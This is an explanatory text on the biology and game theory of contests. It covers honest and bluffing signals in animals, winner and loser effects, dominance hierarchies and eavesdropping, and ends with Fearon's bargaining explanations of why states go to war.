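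An honest signal does not prevent fights if rivals ignore it. Larger male bullfrogs have deeper calls and fight better. Mark Bee played synthetic calls to 82 territorial males, imitating a large rival, a small one or one of the male's own size. Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013) report in *Do Red Deer Stags Use Roar Fundamental Frequency to Assess Rivals?* that male bullfrogs do not respond differently to deeper calls.

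Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon argued in 1979 that red deer stags judge each other by how often they roar. Roaring is tiring, so only a stag in good condition can keep up a high rate.

The resonances of a stag's roar are a guide to his size because they depend on the length of the air passage above his vocal folds. As he roars, he pulls his larynx down towards his breastbone, which lengthens the passage and lowers the resonances. This makes him sound bigger, but the larynx can go no further than the breastbone, so a small stag still cannot match the lowest resonances of a large one. In earlier playback experiments, stags responded more strongly to roars whose resonances indicated a larger rival.

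The pitch of a roar comes from the vibration of the vocal folds, and neither pitch nor the length of the folds is related to a stag's weight. Garcia and colleagues changed only the pitch of recorded roars and played four versions, from 70 to 160 hertz, to each of eight stags in Richmond Park, London. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials and roared back in 30, but pitch did not significantly affect their responses. Eight stags are too few to rule out a small effect, but the contrast with resonances is what we would expect if stags respond to the part of a roar that is hard to fake.

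A signal that cannot be faked is not always easy to distinguish from one that is too costly to fake. Hurd suggests that all toads may already croak so deeply that overcoming the physical limit any further would be too costly. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry's *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* questions whether a physical link between quality and a signal is evidence against cost-based explanations, because selection might favour the link as a way to avoid the cost of dishonesty.

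### Displays that cost the weak more

In the mid-1970s, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some signals are reliable because they are wasteful. An animal can prove that it has strength to spare by wasting some, much as a person might prove wealth by squandering money. Maynard Smith and other theorists were sceptical, and the idea gained wide support only after 1990, when Alan Grafen showed with a mathematical model that it could work.

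Grafen's condition concerns how much fitness an animal loses by displaying a little more. Suppose each further minute of display makes an animal look stronger, which adds 5 to its fitness. The first four minutes also lower a strong animal's fitness by 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a weak animal's by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The strong animal should stop after three minutes and the weak one after two, so rivals can tell them apart. Their total losses from displaying are almost the same, 7 and 6, but the weak animal stops earlier because it would lose 8 in a third minute and gain only 5.

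Since the weak animal never incurs that 8, honesty does not depend on how much cost the animals actually bear. Suppose displaying also attracts females, which is worth 7 to any male that displays at all. Each male still stops at the same point, but the strong male now breaks even and the weak one gains 1 overall. Hurd notes that plausible models produce honest signals whose absolute cost is zero, and that biologists can reasonably disagree about whether to call these handicaps.

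The biologist Tom Getty has argued, against Grafen's model, that the benefit of displaying may also differ between animals. In a contest, a strong animal may gain less by making its rival leave peacefully, because it could have won by force. If each minute of display were worth only 3 to the strong animal and still 5 to the weak one, both would stop after two minutes, and the display would not show which was stronger. A display therefore reveals strength only if the extra burden on the weak animal outweighs any extra benefit it would get from displaying.

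Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that honest signals need not be wasteful. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* used an experiment with human participants to test this view against the view that honest signals must be wasteful. It attributes honesty to trade-offs that differ between high- and low-quality signallers, not to how much high-quality signallers give up to signal.

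### Signals that anyone could make

A raised thumb takes no more effort than a raised middle finger, and a culture could easily swap their meanings. Magnus Enquist showed with a model in 1985 that animals in conflict could also rely on conventions like this. Zahavi and others had thought they could not, because the weak would use whichever signal meant "strong". *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) builds on Enquist's model.

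Two animals want the same prize. Each is strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not its rival's. A strong animal always beats a weak one. Both show one of two free signals at the same moment, and then act. Suppose that strong animals show signal A and weak ones show B, and that every animal follows these rules:

- If the rival shows the same signal, attack at once.
- If the rival shows the stronger signal, flee.
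- If the rival shows the weaker signal, attack after a pause that gives it time to escape.

The pause matters because an animal that a rival attacks at once gets hurt even if it tries to flee.

Now suppose that half the population is strong, the prize is worth 10, and a fight between two weak rivals costs each of them 1. A weak animal that shows A and meets a strong rival loses D. The payoffs to a weak animal are:

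| | against a strong rival | against a weak rival | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Bluffing** | −D | 10 | 5 − D/2 |

Suppose a weak animal meets strong and weak rivals equally often. If it is honest, it flees from strong rivals and gets nothing, and against weak ones it has an even chance of winning 10, minus 1 for fighting, so it averages 2 overall. If it bluffs, it wins 10 by scaring off each weak rival, but strong rivals attack it as an equal and it loses D. Bluffing therefore averages 5 − D/2, which is less than 2 when D exceeds 6. A bluffer averages 1 if D is 8, but 3 if D is 4, in which case honest display breaks down because bluffing does better.

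A strong rival attacks an animal that shows A because most such animals are strong and will attack at once, so hesitating would put it at a disadvantage. It does not attack to enforce the convention. A bluffer suffers because its rival treats the signal as true.

The harm needed to deter bluffing depends on how often a bluffer meets a strong rival. D would have to exceed 18 if only a quarter of the population were strong, but 2 would be enough if three-quarters were. A bigger prize also makes bluffing more tempting, so with half the population strong and a prize of 100, D would have to exceed 51. Conventional signals therefore seem best suited to small disputes, such as those over a few seeds at a bird feeder, where a single peck can do more harm than the food is worth.

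In this model, the convention is less safe if the "strong" signal takes effort. Suppose D is 8, and a strong animal loses 0.5 when it has to drive off a weak rival by force. If giving signal A lowers an animal's payoff by more than 0.25, strong animals do better by showing B and attacking anyway, because they avoid that loss in every contest and lose 0.5 in only half of them. The convention can then survive only in reverse, with weak animals using the signal that takes effort. They will accept a loss of up to 1 to give it, the difference between the 2 they get by honesty and the 1 they get by bluffing. Strong animals will accept less because they have less to lose from a fight.

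Hurd thinks birds' threat displays look more like conventional signals than like indices or handicaps. If so, they are not very informative ones. In a 1979 analysis, Peter Caryl found that few displays led to an attack more than half the time. Later reviewers pointed out that the displays do predict attack, but agreed that they predict it poorly.

### Do rivals punish a false badge?

Some animals always carry a possible signal of strength on their bodies, and experimenters can alter it. Female *Polistes dominula* paper wasps have black facial markings. According to *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, those with more broken-up patterns fight better, and rivals avoid them. The pattern takes only a little pigment, so a weak wasp could presumably grow a broken-up pattern too.

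Experimenters can make a less aggressive wasp bluff by giving it a broken facial pattern, according to *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale did this in 2004, then paired wasps that had never met. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers with unaltered ones. This fits the model, in which a bluffer suffers because stronger rivals treat it as a serious opponent.

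It is unclear how widely the result applies. Several later studies of the same species have challenged the claim that the markings signal status at all. The patterns also vary with body size, temperature and parasite infection, and they differ a lot among six populations that researchers compared, so a pattern that marks a good fighter in one place may mean little in another.

*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment on a cooperative fish that has a horizontal facial stripe that can change shade. Fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls. Fish with artificially paled stripes also received more aggression, 1.5 times as much as controls, although they were not exaggerating. Other fish may attack any individual whose stripe does not match its behaviour, or they may react to an odd-looking face.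 Either response would discourage bluffing, but only the first requires them to detect a false signal.

### The house sparrow's bib

For decades, the black bib on a male house sparrow's throat and chest was the textbook example of a badge of status. Males with bigger bibs were supposed to rank higher in the flock and so win food without fighting. A 2007 analysis of nine studies supported this.

Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, combined 13 published studies with six unpublished datasets. Where they could get the original records, they recalculated the birds' ranks using the same method. The average link between bib size and rank was 0.23 (uncertainty range −0.01 to 0.45), on a scale close to that of an ordinary correlation. A correlation of that size would mean bibs account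 for only about 5% of the variation in rank.

The unpublished data averaged −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the published estimates were 0.50 higher. Published estimates had also shrunk over the years, and the most recent were close to zero.

Small studies help to explain this. The typical estimate came from a group of six birds. If the true correlation were 0.20, a published study would have had an 8.5% chance of detecting it. In a sample that small, a correlation can reach statistical significance only if it is much stronger than the true one, so if journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. But some results were missing because the people who held the data had never tested whether bib size was related to rank, not because they were hiding failures.

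A standard statistical check for publication bias did not detect any. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues could see the bias only because they had the unpublished data. An earlier analysis of many bird species found that badges were linked to dominance overall, but it did not look for unpublished results, so it may have missed the same bias.

The bib might still work as a signal in some conditions. Badges should matter most between strangers, and the analysis could not separate strangers from birds that already knew each other. Only three of the 19 studies took place in the wild, and the only two experiments were inconclusive. But the bib may not reveal much about rank, so for now there is little reason to ask what keeps it an honest signal.

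### Threats from the defenceless

Mantis shrimp use their striking limbs to defend the cavities they live in. Like all crustaceans, they must shed their shells to grow, and for four to ten days afterwards they are soft and cannot hurt a hard-shelled intruder. Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell tested how they defend their homes in this state, and Mykietiak (2010) summarizes their 1983 results in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*. Newly moulted residents spread their striking limbs in a threat display in 15 of 17 trials, while hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19 and tended to attack instead. If an intruder called the bluff, the soft resident always fled.

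Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama. According to the University of Rochester, both the strongest and the weakest animals threatened, and the threats of soft animals often drove opponents away. Hurd uses the display as an example of a vulnerability handicap, a signal that takes no effort to make but exposes the animal to harm if its rival attacks.

Fiddler crabs can bluff for much longer. A male that loses his large claw grows another of about the same length, but the new claw is thinner, has less muscle and never becomes as strong as the original. Other males cannot tell the two types apart by sight. Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, confirmed that regrown claws close with less force in the Australian species *Uca mjoebergi*. About 7.4% of the males in the population they studied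 had a regrown claw.

The bluff worked better for intruders, who started the fights, than for burrow owners. Owners with original claws beat 92 of 98 intruders with original claws and 38 of 44 with regrown ones, so intruders with weak, regrown claws did no worse than others, and perhaps slightly better. But owners with regrown claws won only 24 of 34 fights against intruders with original claws. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest that intruders can choose opponents they are likely to beat, while owners have to face any challenger, including some who are willing to fight in earnest.

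Bluffers can be more common than this. Muramatsu and Koga saw 139 males fighting in a Japanese population of *Uca lactea*, and 29 of them (21%) had regrown claws (*Fighting with an unreliable weapon*). These males tended to fight smaller opponents and to give up if the fight escalated. They won 41.7% of their fights against males with original claws.

Muramatsu and Koga think that males with original claws have developed a counter-tactic. These males persist against opponents with longer claws, and prefer rivals whose large claw is on the same side as their own, because the claws then lock together more tightly and test a weak one. They won 42.9% of their fights against males whose regrown claws were longer than their own. In one case, an intruder evicted an owner whose claw was 42.7% longer. But persisting against a longer claw does not prove that a male takes possible bluffing into account,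 because an animal that assesses only itself would do the same.

### Why rivals keep responding

Bluffing can last because ignoring a threat is dangerous when most threats are genuine. Suppose an intruder that challenges a threatening owner wins a prize worth 10 if the owner is bluffing, because a bluffer flees, but loses 8 if the threat is genuine. By Parker's break-even calculation, challenging brings an average gain only if more than 8/18, or 44%, of threats are bluffs. Below that level, an intruder that cannot tell bluffs from genuine threats does best to retreat from both.

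The danger of challenging a strong animal therefore protects bluffers. If challengers lost only 2 when a threat was genuine, challenging would be worthwhile once bluffs made up more than one in six threats.

*Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) argues on similar grounds that signals need to be honest only on average. Hurd compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit and everyone treats a $20 bill as worth $19. People still accept the bills, and nobody who knows the odds is really being fooled. Hurd and Getty prefer to call such signals ambiguous rather than deceptive.

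If bluffing helps an animal while bluffers are rare, it should spread until rivals challenge more often and it stops helping. Theorists disagree about how readily this balance evolves. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, notes that some computer simulations produced lasting mixtures of honest and cheating animals, while others produced none. In a model from *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both honest and dishonest signals grew to exaggerated sizes, but the honest ones grew larger because they also served as weapons.

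How often animals become weak may also limit bluffing in mantis shrimp and fiddler crabs. A mantis shrimp is soft only for a few days after each moult, and a crab gets a weak claw only after losing a strong one. Both would be worse off if they gave up real strength in order to bluff. The number of bluffers therefore depends largely on how often animals moult or lose claws, and it can stay too low for rivals to benefit from challenging every threat, even if each bluffer benefits from bluffing.

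## How do past contests settle new disputes?

Animals that live near each other meet the same rivals repeatedly, so the result of one contest can settle later disputes. An animal may remember an opponent that beat it and yield at once when they meet again, or a defeat may make it more likely to yield to any opponent. It may also watch others fight and avoid the winner.

When one member of each pair regularly gives way to the other, the group has a dominance hierarchy. The hierarchy is linear if one animal dominates all the others, a second dominates all but the first, and so on. Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, note that small groups tend to have linear hierarchies, while the lower ranks are often unclear in larger groups, such as those of baboons and hyenas.

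Some of this difference is due to chance. If a coin toss decided which animal in each pair was dominant, three animals would still form a linear hierarchy 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of results are circular (A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A). Five animals would form one 12% of the time, and eight only about once in 6,700 groups.

Rank does not always depend on fighting. Examples in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) include female African elephants, which rank by age, and infant vervet monkeys, which often rank high if their mothers do.

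### Remembering an opponent

In *The use of multiple sources of social information in contest behavior*, Hotta, Takeyama and colleagues (2015) tested memory in *Julidochromis transcriptus*, a group-living cichlid. They put pairs of similar-sized males together for 30 minutes, long enough for one to become dominant, then moved them to adjacent tanks with a screen between them. When the researchers removed the screen ten minutes later, the fish returned to their dominant and subordinate roles through the glass without fighting again.

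To test whether the losers had become timid with everyone, Hotta and colleagues also paired winners with losers from other contests. They found no sign that earlier winners dominated these unfamiliar losers, which suggests that the fish in the first experiment recognized each other. However, this comparison used only 12 pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect.

*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) models two animals that meet repeatedly and can learn who is stronger only by fighting. In the most successful strategies, the animals assessed each other for a limited period, then settled into a stable relationship without fights. The best length for this period depended on how harmful fights were and how unequal the rivals were. Peaceful sharing was stable only when fighting did little harm and the rivals were similar in strength.

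In one version of the model, an animal starts by believing that every chance of winning, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. It then estimates its chance as (wins + 1)/(fights + 2), which falls from one-half to one-third after a single loss. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and fighting subtracts 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.6 from the loser's. By Parker's break-even calculation, an animal then needs more than a 40% chance of winning, so after one loss it would expect to lose more than it gains from another fight alone. Fighting again may still be worthwhile, because an animal that learns it is stronger than its rival can benefit in every later meeting.

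### Winner and loser effects

Winning a contest can make an animal more likely to win its next one, which is called a winner effect. A loser effect is the opposite change after a loss. Both effects can occur against a new opponent, so they don't depend on the animal recognizing its rival.

In an experiment that Smith and Dukas describe, Bakker and colleagues gave male sticklebacks a win by putting another fish into their home tank, or a defeat by putting them into another male's tank. Each male then met an inexperienced fish of the same size in a new tank. Of the earlier winners, 65% won again, and every earlier loser lost again.

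Past wins and losses can also affect behavior other than fighting. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, experimenters made male mosquitofish winners or losers by housing them with a smaller or larger opponent for 24 hours. Each male then had to swim down a narrow corridor past another fish to reach females. Winners were more likely than losers to get through, but only when the fish in the way was a larger male. The difference was still there a week later.

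It matters that the experimenters decided who won, because animals that win an ordinary fight tend to be stronger already. If half the population is strong, strong animals always beat weak ones, and equals have even chances, then three-quarters of the winners of randomly paired fights will be strong. Even if experience has no effect, the winners as a group will go on to beat 62.5% of randomly chosen new opponents. This looks like a winner effect but only reflects their strength. Matching rivals by size reduces the problem but leaves differences in skill, health and motivation.

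*Winner and loser effects* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined 168 measurements from arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, insects, mammals and reptiles. Earlier winners won about two-thirds of their later fights, and earlier losers lost about two-thirds of theirs. The effects did not differ significantly between studies that randomly assigned animals to win or lose and studies in which animals selected themselves as winners or losers. Yan and colleagues had suspected that self-selection would produce larger effects, and they still advise against it.

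People may respond in the same way. Smith and Dukas told participants they were playing two rounds of a shooting video game against other people, but secretly assigned them at random to weak or strong computer opponents in the first round. In the second round, everyone faced the same moderately difficult opponent, and the first-round winners did better than the losers.

### Learning one's own strength

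A winner may fight harder next time because winning raised its estimate of its own strength. In *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, Perkes and Laskowski (2025) modelled this with Bayes' rule, the most accurate way to revise an estimate from new evidence. Their simulated animals judge an opponent's size quite well but are unsure of their own. "Size" stands for any lasting trait that helps an animal win.

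Each animal's performance in a contest is 0.7 × (size/100) + 0.3 × effort. Effort runs from 0 to 1, and each animal sets it equal to its estimated chance of winning. The animal with the lower performance wins with probability ½ × (lower/higher)^6.3, so animals that perform equally have even chances.

Suppose an animal thinks it is equally likely to be of size 40, 50 or 60, and beats an opponent of size 50 when both put in an effort of 0.5. To update its beliefs, it multiplies the probability of each size by the chance that an animal of that size would have won, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

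| Possible size | Probability before | Chance of this win | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 33% | 19% | 13% |
| **50** | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| **60** | 33% | 78% | 53% |

The winner's average estimate of its own size rises from 50 to 54. If its real size is 50, it is no stronger than before, but it now puts an effort of about 0.64 into a contest with another animal of size 50. If the new opponent still puts in 0.5, the earlier winner has a 70% chance of winning again. An animal that lost the first contest would lower its estimate to 46 and have only a 28% chance of winning the next. These figures are close to the two-thirds in the meta-analysis, but they depend on how much Perkes and Laskowski chose to let effort contribute to winning.

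A surprising result should change the estimate more than an expected one. In the same example, beating an opponent of size 60 raises the estimate to 55, while beating one of size 40 raises it to only 52. Each contest should also change the estimate less as an animal gains experience, because it has less left to learn. Perkes and Laskowski propose these two patterns as tests. If either pattern is missing from an animal's winner and loser effects, the animal probably isn't updating in this way, though other kinds of learning could produce both.

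In simulated groups of five, contests became less intense as animals learned their own sizes and smaller ones began to yield quickly. This learning can therefore save effort, even though winning sometimes makes an animal overconfident.

### When the top ranks take most of the reproduction

An animal that stops competing after a loss still needs some way to reproduce. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated groups of eight animals that learn from their contests whether to be aggressive or submissive. In the simulation, fighting weakened an animal and increased its risk of dying before it bred. They varied how much of reproduction depended on rank, and how much of that portion went to the top ranks.

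Most pairs settled their ranks in their first contest, so most injuries came early in the season. Fighting did more damage when more reproduction depended on rank and when the top ranks took a larger share of that reproduction. If all reproduction depended on rank and each step up brought the same gain, the lowest-ranked animals suffered more damage than the highest-ranked, because they still had something to gain by fighting but were usually weaker and lost more condition in each round.

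The pattern changed when 80% of reproduction in the model was open to every survivor and the top-ranked animal took the rest. The lowest-ranked animals then fought less than the top-ranked ones, because they could still breed and had little chance of reaching the top rank. Leimar and Bshary call this opting out. Evolution in the model favoured strong loser effects under these conditions.

As one such alternative, low-ranking male chimpanzees sometimes lead a female away from the group for days or weeks before she ovulates, and these absences account for about 30% of conceptions, according to Smith and Dukas.

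The hierarchy depended on fighting being harmful. When Leimar and Bshary removed both the loss of condition and the risk of death from fighting, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed.

### Learning from other animals' fights

Watching a fight could give an animal some of the same information without the risk. Lee Dugatkin and Ryan Earley put two male green swordtails on one side of a partition and a third male on the other. Males that watched through a clear partition were later less likely to defeat the winner than males behind an opaque one, according to innovations-report's *Eavesdropping occurs among animals, finds evolutionary biologist*.

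However, an opaque partition hides the fish as well as the fight. Green and colleagues note that male swordtails also fight differently after seeing a future opponent outside a contest, so this comparison alone does not show that the watchers had learned who won.

The experiment in *Social dominance modulates eavesdropping in zebrafish* dealt with this problem by letting every observer see both fighters for 30 minutes before the fight. Some observers then watched the fight for another 30 minutes, while a screen hid it from the rest. Afterwards, only dominant observers that had seen the fight paid more attention to the loser. This shows that they learned something from the fight, but not that it affected their decisions to attack or retreat.

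According to Hotta and colleagues, Siamese fighting fish also use what they see in other males' fights. They found no such effect in the cichlid they studied, in which a male did not become submissive towards the winner of a contest just from watching it.

The cichlids did seem able to combine a fight they had watched with one of their own. In each trio, fish C watched fish A beat fish B, and then B watched C fight A. In 12 of 17 trios C won, and the researchers then put B and C in adjacent tanks. The two had never fought, but C behaved as the dominant fish and B as the subordinate. Inferring that C should beat B because C beat A and A beat B is called transitive inference. Experiments have found that pinyon jays, which are highly social birds, also infer their rank relative to strangers this way.

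Another possible explanation for the cichlid result is that C really was stronger or more aggressive than B, since C had beaten the fish that beat B. Winners did not dominate losers in the 12 pairs drawn from separate contests, which is partial evidence against this explanation. But C had beaten a previous winner, which is a harder test than those winners had passed, so the gap in strength was probably larger between B and C than within those pairs.

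### When an early result is wrong

A lucky win can make the weaker animal dominant if the loser never challenges it again. Suppose one animal would win 60% of its fights with another. If they accept the result of their first fight, the weaker animal becomes dominant 40% of the time. If they continue until one is three wins ahead, this falls to 23%, but they need about eight fights on average.

Luck can create a hierarchy among animals that start out equal. In Kura and colleagues' model, each animal has a score for fighting ability that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined score. Suppose two animals start at 1, so that each has a 50% chance of winning the first fight, and each result changes a score by 10%. After one fight, their scores are 1.1 and 0.9, so the winner has a 55% chance of winning the next. If it does, the scores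 become 1.21 and 0.81. If animals retreat when their score is less than 70% of their opponent's, the loser will now retreat. More than half of such pairs would settle their ranks after two fights.

Perkes and Laskowski's equal-sized animals, by contrast, did not form a stable linear hierarchy, because those that judged themselves accurately learned that they could win and kept competing. A linear hierarchy appeared only when the researchers made winners grow, as they might if winning brought more food. In many species winners also gain territory, and holding it can make them harder to beat.

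Whether animals recover from unlucky losses depends partly on whether they keep getting evidence of their strength. Perkes and Laskowski describe an earlier model by Fawcett and Johnstone in which animals either fight fully or yield. Losers often kept yielding, so they never found out that they had been unlucky. In Perkes and Laskowski's own model, even an animal that makes little effort sometimes wins, and unlucky animals tend to recover.

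Strength usually outweighs early luck in Leimar and Bshary's simulations. The average correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.85–0.89 in most of them. It was 0.75–0.80 when only the top-ranked animal gained from its rank, because the order of the others then mattered less.

### When strength changes

The result of a past contest can also become outdated as the rivals' strength changes. In Hall and colleagues' model, neither animal ever gets stronger or weaker, but in nature, young animals grow and old ones decline. Leimar and Bshary point to field studies in which top-ranked animals are replaced within a single season because of exhaustion and injury.

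The rule (wins + 1)/(fights + 2) handles such changes badly. An animal that has lost all three of its fights with a rival puts its chances at 20%. If it then stops fighting, the estimate stays at 20%, even if the rival weakens so much that the rival would now lose most fights. The dominant animal is slow to adjust too. After 18 straight wins it puts its chances at 95%, and two defeats lower this only to 86%.

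Animals could keep their assessments of rivals up to date by giving recent contests more weight, and many do seem to respond more to their latest results. Winner and loser effects that fade could serve the same purpose, because an animal no longer deterred by its last defeat will test its rivals again. In many species, subordinates also challenge dominants from time to time. All of these habits lead to some fights that remembered results would have prevented.

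### Fighting for a reputation

A subordinate could update what it knows about a rival more safely by watching it fight someone else. But when others are watching, a win can also scare off future opponents, which makes fighting more worthwhile. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports on Rufus Johnstone's model, which adds eavesdroppers to the Hawk–Dove game. In the model, an eavesdropper attacks an opponent that lost its last contest and gives way to one that won.

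With V = 4 and C = 10, the three types do equally well when 40% of the population are Hawks, 46% are eavesdroppers and 14% are Doves. Hawks are as common as without eavesdroppers, but most of the Doves have been replaced by eavesdroppers, which attack in half of their contests. Both rivals attack in 33% of all contests, up from 16% without eavesdroppers, and the average payoff drops from 1.2 to about 0.37.

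Each eavesdropper still benefits from avoiding recent winners, which are mostly Hawks. If the same number of attacks were aimed at random opponents, both rivals would attack in 40% of contests instead of 33%. Eavesdropping therefore prevents some fights, but it encourages enough extra aggression to make fights more common overall.

In Johnstone's model, all animals are equally strong, so a past win is a sign that an animal attacks, not that it fights well. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt later analysed a version in which strength varies, so watchers can learn something about it from a contest's result. In the model from *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, eavesdropping generally made escalated fights more common, but it could make them rarer when rivals were related. Among sufficiently close relatives, Doves took over and the fighting stopped.

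## Why do people and states fight when a settlement would cost less?

An animal in a contest can usually only stay or leave. People can also talk, divide the prize and put the terms in writing, so their fights are harder to explain. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, contrasts an older explanation of wars between states, that states fight for what they hope to gain, with a newer one that treats war as a failure of bargaining.

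### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that the hope of gain alone cannot explain a war. He modelled war as a lottery in which the winner takes the prize but both sides suffer losses by fighting. Both would therefore be better off if they agreed on the same outcome beforehand.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, A has a 70% chance of winning a war for it, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 60 from war (70 minus 10) and B expects 20 (30 minus 10). Both sides would therefore prefer any split that gives A between 60 and 80 to war, and this set of splits is called the bargaining range.

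The width of the range is the combined cost of fighting, here 20. If A's chance of winning were only 30%, the range would move to 20–40 but stay just as wide. An imbalance of strength therefore means the weaker side should get less, but does not by itself cause war. If fighting cost each side only 2, the range would be 4 wide, and an offer would be more likely to fall outside it. Costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if it expects few casualties.

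Leaders who dislike gambling would accept a wider range of settlements, including somewhat less than 60, to avoid the risk of losing everything. The model assumes that leaders weigh the costs of war sensibly and bear those costs themselves. Fearon thought it very important in practice that some leaders start wars whose costs fall on other people, but he set this aside to ask why even a state without that problem might fight.

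### When both sides expect to win

One possible reason is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If B thinks A's chance of winning is only 40%, B expects 50 from war and will offer A at most 50. A still wants at least 60, so no split is acceptable to both. A smaller disagreement would only narrow the range of acceptable splits. If B put A's chance at 55%, any split giving A between 60 and 65 would still suit both.

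Two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 100%. If the excess, multiplied by the value of the prize, is greater than the combined cost of fighting, no settlement is acceptable to both sides. Here the estimates are 70% and 60%, so the excess is 30%. For a prize worth 100, that comes to 30, which is more than the combined cost of 20.

Fearon asked how two rational states could disagree so much. He drew on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. A disagreement must therefore come from private information, such as a secret plan or better knowledge of one's own troops, or from a failure of reasoning. Each side should also realize that the other knows things it doesn't, and adjust its estimate. Robert Aumann showed that two rational people cannot hold different estimates of the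 same event if the difference is common knowledge between them.

Political scientists still dispute whether mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that it cannot if war happens only when both sides choose it over a settlement. Each side's willingness to fight is then evidence that its private information is favourable, which should make the other less confident. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this result depends on assuming that either side can secure peace by itself. In most bargaining models, one side makes a demand and the other must accept it or fight. A state that wants peace on moderate terms cannot impose them on an opponent that demands more, so optimism on both sides can still lead to war.

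War is also possible when the two sides agree about who would win, because one may not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose both put A's chance at 70%, and A thinks there is an 80% chance that war would cost B 20 and a 20% chance that it would cost B only 10. If A demands 80, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept if its cost is 20 and fight if its cost is 10. Demanding 90 gives A an 80% chance of getting 90 and a 20% chance of getting 60 from war. That averages 84, compared with 80 from the smaller demand, so A does better by risking war.

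Because A's choice is a gamble, the model cannot predict which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

The same reasoning applies to people who go to court instead of settling. Fearon notes that early studies of lawsuits explained failures to settle by conflicting expectations about the verdict, while later ones traced those expectations to what each side privately knew about its case.

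### Why talking may not close the gap

B can't avoid the war in the last example just by telling A that fighting would cost it only 10. B would also want to say this if its true cost were 20, because A would demand 80 instead of 90 if it believed the statement. A therefore learns nothing from it. Fearon showed that if B can say anything without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B says, unless A chooses among its demands at random.

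In the weeks before the First World War, German leaders largely ignored Russia's warnings because they knew that Russia had reason to sound firm whether or not it would fight. On 18 July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. To avoid looking like the aggressor, Germany's chancellor hid how strongly he backed Austria. This may have delayed a clear British warning until 29 July.

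A state can make its threats more believable by doing something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing troops or making a public promise its leaders would be embarrassed to break. This works like a handicap signal. But many of these actions make it harder to back down, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is willing to fight.

Revealing military strength can also reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of its own recently reformed army. Historians mostly agree that Japan would have accepted a compromise, but Russia refused to make one, partly because it did not think Japan would dare to attack. Russia would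 have had no reason to believe a mere announcement that the Japanese army was good, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack.

A military plan can lose its value once the enemy knows about it, whereas in most of the animal contests described so far, a stronger animal loses little by letting its rival see how large it is.

Reputation gives states another reason to fight. A state may fight over a prize that is not worth a war if giving way would make other states think it has much to lose from fighting. Fearon suggests that a small state may also fight a war it expects to lose so that others will see it as hard to subdue.

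### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree completely about their strength can still fight because one cannot be trusted to keep a settlement later. This is called a commitment problem. Courts and police can enforce many agreements between people, but no authority can reliably enforce agreements between states.

An advantage to striking first can create such a problem. Suppose that A has an 85% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 55% chance if B does, and that each side still loses 10 by fighting. A will attack unless it gets at least 75 from a settlement. B expects 35 from attacking first, so it will attack if A gets more than 65. No split satisfies both. Both would prefer a 70–30 split to war, but each would do even better by launching a surprise attack. If A's chances were 75% and 65% instead, any split giving it between 65 and 75 would hold.

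Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders believed strongly in that advantage in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

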